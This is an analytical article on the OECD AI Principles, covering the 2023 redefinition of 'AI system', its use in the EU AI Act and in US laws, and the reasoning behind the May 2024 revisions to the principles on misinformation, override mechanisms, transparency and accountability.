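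All three count as AI under either wording. The revision mainly removed the need to interpret the 2019 text so broadly, and it helped most with language models.

### What "infers" is supposed to do

In its November post, the OECD explained that a system "infers" when it passes an input through one or more models and their algorithms to compute an output. Its example is a neural network that classifies the object in an image from the image's pixels. According to the memorandum, the term should be understood as "also referring to the build phase", when a model is derived from data or other inputs.

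The difference could affect whether, for example, a payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly wage counts as AI. The program receives an input and computes an output with an algorithm, so on the post's account only the word "model" could exclude it from the definition, and a formula is arguably a very simple model. If inference has to include the building phase, the program looks much less like AI, because an accountant typed in the formula and no system derived it from data.

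The grammar supports the memorandum's extension, since the system infers *how* to generate outputs. But the payroll formula could still count as an AI system, because the memorandum also covers models that people develop manually, as in older "symbolic" AI, where experts write down the knowledge that the program reasons with. The wording also fits most machine learning awkwardly, because the training process works out the "how" before the finished system is in use.

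Mitchell objects to the word for a different reason. Outside machine learning, she writes, "infers" suggests thought and judgement, so it encourages people to imagine a mind. She also argues that some well-known AI systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, do not infer in either the everyday or the technical sense. The OECD, however, uses Deep Blue as an example of a system that does infer in the OECD's technical sense. Engineers gave it the rules, which let it play legal moves, but its good moves came from its ability to reason about how the game might go. Mitchell is right, though, that few readers would guess that meaning from the definition alone.

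### Whether the definition is too broad

Mitchell's best example is a traditional weather forecast, which seems to meet every condition in the 2023 text, though few people would call it AI. Sensors measure temperature and pressure, equations from physics turn the measurements into predictions, and farmers adjust their planting dates in response.

The OECD does not really deny this. *What is AI* describes a continuum with "no clear red line", and the memorandum calls the definition inclusive, covering simple systems as well as complex ones. The OECD says that anyone applying the definition in a particular setting may need "additional criteria" to narrow it. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name*, similarly wanted a broad definition in the EU's AI Act, with a new AI Office to tailor it to particular sectors and uses. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook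 for policymakers, also assumes that no single definition is correct.

This is a good answer for a Recommendation, which imposes no fines. It is less satisfactory for a law, because whoever writes the extra criteria then has to do the hard part of defining an AI system. Mitchell knows of no practitioners in industry who use the definition. But Nathan Walker, who teaches AI ethics and law at Rutgers University, points out that BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, has recommended it to lawmakers. They can both be right, since lobbyists need a legal definition far more often than engineers do.

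Sun and colleagues object instead to the OECD's increasingly loose use of "AI model", a term that does not appear in the definition. They searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most official definitions descend from OECD texts. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment. Its 2022 classification framework merged the model with the operational logic and described models as interacting with environments. The memorandum calls a model "a core component" of an AI system, but elsewhere treats it as a representation, as any function from inputs to outputs, or as a policy for choosing actions.

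The confusion matters because standards bodies and legislators drew on these papers. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers of models and providers of systems, so it needs a clear boundary between the two. Sun and colleagues cite Italy, whose data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023. The ban applied to the service, but the underlying model may already have contained personal data.

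The memorandum itself states that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist" and leaves liability to individual jurisdictions. The criticism of the OECD's supporting papers is fair, but it applies less to the definition of an AI system, which Sun and colleagues simplify slightly and use as the basis for their own.

### The EU AI Act and other laws

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act repeats most of the 2023 wording. The main difference is that the Act moves autonomy and adaptiveness from the OECD's second sentence, on how AI systems differ from one another, into the main sentence. There, a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The first phrase is from the 2019 definition, and the OECD dropped it because it was open to misreading.

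The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some autonomy as a necessary condition, so a system that people operate entirely by hand falls outside the EU's AI Act. They treat adaptiveness as optional because the definition uses the word "may". The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, and the final version is dated 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

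The Commission agrees with the memorandum that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the building phase, and cites it for the division of a system's life into building and use. The memorandum now helps to explain a binding law, although it is not part of the OECD Recommendation, which is itself non-binding.

The Commission excludes more systems than the OECD does. The Act's preamble excludes systems that run only on rules written by people to carry out operations automatically. The guidelines also exclude several kinds of software, including simple averages used as forecasts and physics-based weather models that use machine learning only to speed up the calculation. This rules out something close to Mitchell's example, at least in the EU. But the guidelines also exclude a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by preset rules, which is roughly how the core of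 Deep Blue worked. Such a program therefore falls under the OECD definition but seems to be excluded from the EU's, although the wording of the two is nearly the same. The OECD also uses the hand-written driving system to illustrate its definition, whereas its status under the Act would depend on whether its rules counted as encoded knowledge from which it reasons or as plain instructions.

The Commission accepts that some of the excluded systems can infer "in a narrow manner", but leaves them out because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Nobody could derive these criteria from the definition. Excluding a system matters less than it might appear, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Sun and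 colleagues still quoted Article 3(1) in its original wording in March 2026.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI stays closer to the OECD definition. Article 2 keeps the definition's two sentences almost word for word, including the separate sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness.

U.S. laws use both the 2019 and 2023 definitions. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 uses the 2019 wording, including "human-defined objectives", and adds three steps (perceiving, abstracting into models, formulating options) that closely follow the expert group's longer version. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, uses the 2023 wording without the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. It narrows its scope much as the memorandum suggests, by focusing on systems used for consequential decisions such as hiring and housing, and exempting tools like calculators and spell-checkers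 unless they make such decisions.

Walker, writing for Custis and colleagues, wants Congress to replace the 2020 federal definition of AI, which Presidents Biden and Trump used in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. The definition does not mention generated content or systems that change after release. Walker thinks it can still cover generative AI, because generation relies on prediction, but worries that the failure to mention generated content leaves room to argue otherwise.

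## The May 2024 update and the reasons given for each change

In 2019 the Council gave the digital policy committee five years, until 22 May 2024, to report on how governments used the Recommendation. The definition of an AI system changed while the committee was preparing this report. The other changes came with the report itself, C/MIN(2024)17, dated 24 April 2024.

### The questionnaire and the report

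The OECD decided during 2023 to revise the text, probably before it asked governments for their views. Borneo Bulletin's *AI principles set to be revised next year* reports that Yoshiki Takeuchi, a deputy secretary-general, told a Japanese newspaper that the organisation expected to revise the Principles by the end of 2024, and named transparency and misinformation as issues. The eventual changes covered both subjects.

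In December 2023, delegates to the Working Party on AI Governance received a questionnaire about the Recommendation and advanced AI. The section on advanced AI used questions from a survey of G7 members for the Hiroshima AI Process. Delegates chose the five greatest opportunities and five greatest risks of generative AI for their countries from lists provided. Productivity gains ranked first among the opportunities, closely followed by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. Cybersecurity threats and disinformation were the top risks, ahead of bias and discrimination and risks to safety.

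These rankings rest on few answers. The OECD counted 17 respondents on opportunities and only seven on risks. "Seven" could be an error for "seventeen", since both questions were in the same questionnaire, but even 17 is little more than a third of the 46 governments that had joined by then. By "most Adherents", the report can only mean most of those that replied. The low response matters because the OECD cites Adherents' priorities, along with those of the G7, as a reason for adding a reference to misinformation to the 2024 text.

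The working party developed the report for the committee, which proposed the revisions along with it. The report concluded that the Recommendation remained "fit for purpose overall" but needed updating. It is dated 20 days after the committee approved the new wording, yet it still describes the revisions as changes that "could" be made. Delegates may well have worked from earlier drafts, but it is safer to read the report as the committee's explanation of a text it had already settled than as the argument that led to that text.

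### The ministers' meeting in Paris

Japan chaired the OECD Council's ministerial meeting on 2–3 May 2024, for the first time in ten years. The OECD's *Who's Who* (2024) lists Prime Minister Fumio Kishida as chair, with five ministers: Takeaki Matsumoto (internal affairs and communications), Yōko Kamikawa (foreign affairs), Ken Saitō (economy, trade and industry), Tarō Kōno (digital transformation) and Yoshitaka Shindō (economic and fiscal policy). Mexico and the Netherlands were vice-chairs. Finance minister Rogelio Ramírez de la O is listed first for Mexico, and deputy prime minister Karien van Gennip for the Netherlands.

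Matsumoto was the Japanese minister most involved with the Principles. He chaired the AI half of a session on "emerging challenges", where ministers discussed the revision (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level*, 2024). Guests and companies also joined the discussion (Iida, *Japan's AI Strategy*, 2024). The ministers adopted the text at the closing ceremony. Kōno, the digital minister, chaired the session on data flows (Japan's Digital Agency, *Digital Minister Kono attended the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting 2024*, 2024).

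Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also claims some influence on the content, saying that the OECD reviewed the governance of generative AI "in alignment with the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process", which Japan had led in the G7 the year before. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal tracker, reports that the OECD Principles contributed to the Hiroshima documents. Both accounts are plausible, since the G7's work came after the 2019 text and before the 2024 text. Iida chaired both the G7 working group and the OECD committee, and was well placed to carry ideas between them.

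### Misinformation, misuse and switching systems off

Under Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, AI actors should now address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". Under Principle 1.4, on safety, mechanisms should be in place to "bolster information integrity", the OECD's term for people's access to accurate, evidence-based and plural sources of information. The OECD said it made both changes because generative AI produces increasingly convincing fakes, which can distort public debate and markets, incite violence and threaten elections and other democratic processes.

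The Recommendation does not describe any such mechanism, but in Paris Kishida promised support for one candidate, technology that verifies who sent a piece of content. Both clauses also require respect for freedom of expression. Neither specifies who decides what counts as misinformation, the question governments would find hardest to agree on.

The 2019 text already expected AI systems to work safely under "foreseeable use or misuse", and that phrase is still in principle 1.4. Since 2024, principle 1.2 has also asked AI actors for safeguards against "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse", without limiting this to what they could foresee. For example, the new clause covers someone using a company's customer service chatbot to write fraudulent emails, or an employee relying on it for legal advice it was never meant to give. The OECD reasoned that AI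 systems adapt easily to tasks their designers did not intend, that malicious actors could use them for cyber-attacks, and that people make mistakes. The update also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" in the same sentence of principle 1.2.

The other addition to principle 1.4 concerns systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". It appears to mean that mechanisms should exist for people to override, repair or decommission these systems safely. The OECD tied this clause to the debate about humans losing control of AI systems, which it called a key topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

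But the clause does not mention people. The OECD's background note describes systems that can be "decommissioned safely by human interaction", whereas the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the adopted text, has "decommissioned safely as needed". The April report does not have the extra words either, so whoever wrote the note probably added them in summarising. The difference matters because a program that automatically shuts down a misbehaving model would satisfy the adopted clause, but arguably not the note's version. The note is still a fair account of the general intention, since principle 1.2 includes human oversight and, under the Recommendation, the principles are to be considered as a whole.

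The OECD's report, background note and press release all give "generative AI" as a main reason for the update, yet the phrase appears nowhere in the Recommendation's operative text. The text covers generative systems mainly through the word "content", which was added to the definition of an AI system in 2023 and to the transparency principle in 2024. The text will therefore not look dated if people stop using the term "generative AI". However, the Recommendation has no separate rules for generative systems, although some Adherents had asked for guidance specific to them.

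### Transparency and accountability

The OECD describes its changes to the transparency principle as clarifications, but they also alter its substance slightly, strengthening it in some respects and weakening it in others.

The 2024 text calls for fuller explanations for more people, but it is less definite about what to give people adversely affected by an AI system, who have the strongest claim to an explanation. Under the 2019 text, a woman refused a loan by her bank's AI system should have been able to challenge the outcome "based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 text moves the plain explanation to a different clause, on helping everyone affected to understand the output, including customers whose loans the bank approved. The explanation should now also cover the sources of the data, but the bank should provide it only "where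 feasible and useful", a condition that the 2019 principle did not contain. For the woman's challenge, the text now calls only for "information" that enables her to make it. The OECD did not explain the new condition, but may have added it because developers of large models cannot always trace why a system produced a given answer.

A less ambiguous change is that general information about a system should now include its "capabilities and limitations".

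The accountability principle grew the most. In 2019 it was one sentence, and the duties to keep systems traceable and to manage risk were under robustness, security and safety. The OECD moved both duties to accountability because they apply to all the principles and to every phase of a system's life. For example, an AI actor can use records of its data and decisions to answer a complaint about discrimination as well as one about a crash.

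The committee then added responsible business conduct, including co-operation with suppliers, users and others. The report's examples of these others include hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. This change has the clearest link to outside experts, because the OECD credits the thinking of its Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, though it names none of the experts.

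The list of risks to manage also changed. In 2019 it read "privacy, digital security, safety and bias". In 2024 "bias" became "harmful bias", meaning bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. A medical system that gives weight to a patient's age is biased in a loose statistical sense, but that bias can be useful. The OECD also added intellectual property, a concern it said had "increased dramatically" with generative AI. Elsewhere in the report, the OECD mentions disputes over unlicensed training material and over who owns what a system produces. The Recommendation takes no position on these disputes. The OECD added labour rights to the list without a separate explanation, although principle 1.2 had mentioned them since 2019.

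### The remaining changes

| Place in the text | 2019 | 2024 | Reason in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Growth, sustainable development and well-being | Adds "environmental sustainability" | Its importance has grown considerably |
| 1.2, heading | Human-centred values and fairness | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy | To match the text below it and reflect concern about privacy |
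| 2.1 | Research and open datasets | Adds open science and open-source tools; "inappropriate" bias becomes "harmful" | Open science and tools have been critical to AI's development |
| 2.2 | "Digital ecosystem" | Ecosystem should be "inclusive, dynamic, sustainable, and interoperable" | To give diverse users access and spell out what they need, such as computing power |
| 2.3 | "Enabling policy environment" | Adds "interoperable governance", outcome-based approaches and co-operation between jurisdictions | The old heading was too broad, and separate rules should be compatible |
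| 2.4 | Support for displaced workers; better jobs | Adds social protection and better public services | Social protection is one way to support workers, and AI could improve services |
| 2.5 | "Metrics" | "Indicators" | A clearer term |
| AI system lifecycle | Four phases | Seven phases, from planning to retirement | A simpler description that the OECD and the US standards institute already used |
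| AI knowledge | Skills and resources for taking part in the lifecycle | Adds managing risks | People need to know how to manage risks |

The environmental change looks modest compared with the OECD's explanation for it. The OECD discusses the energy and water that AI systems consume and the resulting greenhouse gas emissions, and it interprets principle 1.1 as endorsing energy-efficient designs. The principle itself mentions none of this. A government that read only the Recommendation would learn that AI should promote environmental sustainability, but not that the computing AI requires also harms the environment.

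In the text, the OECD uses "interoperable" to describe both technical systems that can work together and national rules that are compatible and can deal with shared problems, even if the rules differ. The need for compatible rules became more pressing as the number of national AI policies grew, and the OECD regards such compatibility as central to its mandate.

Parts of the draft were in circulation before the OECD's committee approved it on 4 April 2024. The Council of Europe finalised its AI convention in mid-March and, according to the OECD, used the "proposed revised definition" of the AI lifecycle. The new definition includes adapting existing models to specific tasks, which fits the now common practice of building products on a general model that another company trained.

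### Reception, and the objection that the text is too weak

The update seems to have attracted less comment than the original. The International Organisation of Employers reported it largely in the OECD's own terms, calling the Principles a "global blueprint". A board member of Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, attended the Paris meeting, but his talk with Kōno was about data governance. The trade unions and civil society groups that were vocal in 2018 and 2019 do not appear to have published a comparable assessment of the update. The unions might have welcomed its references to social protection and labour rights, though these again came without any commitment of money.

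Commentators mostly explained the changes. Menaf's *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* is favourable but contains two errors. It attributes to principle 1.4 a requirement for human intervention that appears only in the background note. It also emphasises a shift in recommendation 2.4 from labour market "transition" to "transformation", but the heading already used "transformation" in 2019, and the clause on a "fair transition" for workers is still there. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, compared only the five principles because it considered the recommendations to governments "less tangible".

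The Recommendation is still non-binding, and the law firm White & Case notes that such principles "impose no legal obligations on businesses". Several of the 2024 additions also have qualifiers that allow exceptions. Mechanisms to override a system should exist "as appropriate", and those for information integrity "where technically feasible". Neither clause specifies who should provide the mechanisms, although the Recommendation calls on all AI actors to implement the principles according to their roles.

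*Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post that does not necessarily represent the organisation's official view, defends non-binding principles on the grounds that each government can adapt them to its own circumstances "at a manageable pace". Countries with very different legal systems can then work towards the same standard. This is a good reason for a government to sign, but it offers less to someone harmed by an AI system, who would need a national law.

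The post also presents the Principles as addressing "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations, "rather than hypothetical scenarios". This is in tension with the clause on overriding systems, which the OECD had justified a few weeks earlier by citing a "potential risk" of losing control. The two may be compatible, since a way to switch off a faulty system is useful even if no one loses control of a powerful one. But the post understates what the committee had done.

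Some Adherents told the OECD that the values-based principles were hard to turn into practical measures because they are so general. Several thought the Principles insufficient on their own and wanted regulation as well, and one wanted more work on whether they are effective, particularly against the risks of the most advanced systems. Other suggestions included separate guidance for developers and users. The update made some clauses more specific, but the Principles remain general, so the criticism that they are hard to put into practice still applies.

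### Evidence that governments use the Principles

The OECD found that 41 Adherents had a national AI strategy by January 2024 and that three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The 46 Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of the 1,020 AI policy initiatives in its database, which covered 70 jurisdictions. For each of the ten principles, the OECD concluded that "evidence indicates progress".

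These numbers show a lot of activity but give much less evidence of what caused it. National contact points report their own governments' policies twice a year, and the OECD sorts these under the principles they relate to. An initiative can therefore count as implementation even if the people who wrote it never looked at the Recommendation. For example, the report lists under transparency a French law on the algorithms that public bodies use, which was passed in 2016, three years before the Principles existed. The OECD relied on the same kind of self-reported initiatives for its 2023 study of implementation. The body that proposed the Recommendation also produced the report on its success.

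Explicit borrowing is better evidence. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on the Principles. Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector, and the UK based its cross-sector principles for regulators on them. These cases show that officials read the Principles and found them useful. It is harder to tell whether any AI system works differently as a result, and counting policies cannot show that. The OECD was developing an index of AI policy when it wrote the report. Its website now offers one that "assesses countries' progress" in implementing the Recommendation, according to the menu beside the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

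### Adherents and the next review

The EU joined when the ministers adopted the revised text. Its member governments had examined the draft on 23 April 2024 and raised no reservations about substance or procedure, according to the Council of the EU. On 3 May, the OECD (2024) announced that there were now 47 Adherents: the 38 OECD members, eight non-members and the EU.

Saudi Arabia has joined since then. Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* counts it among ten adopters from outside the OECD. The total is 48 if the ten include the EU, and 49 if they do not, in which case another country must also have joined. The Global Partnership on AI, which merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024, has a separate membership. According to the OECD, it has had 46 member countries since February 2026. Ukraine, for example, is an Adherent but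 not one of the 46.

The Council has not revised the Recommendation since; the OECD's 2026 edition lists no change after 3 May 2024. On 19 February 2026 the OECD published guidance on AI for multinational companies, which AlgeriaTech describes as a non-binding interpretation of both the AI Principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinationals. Adherents had asked for such guidance during the review, and it adds some detail to the 2024 clause on responsible business conduct.

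The committee must next report to the Council within five years of the revision, by 3 May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. It can propose changes sooner, as it did with the definition in 2023.
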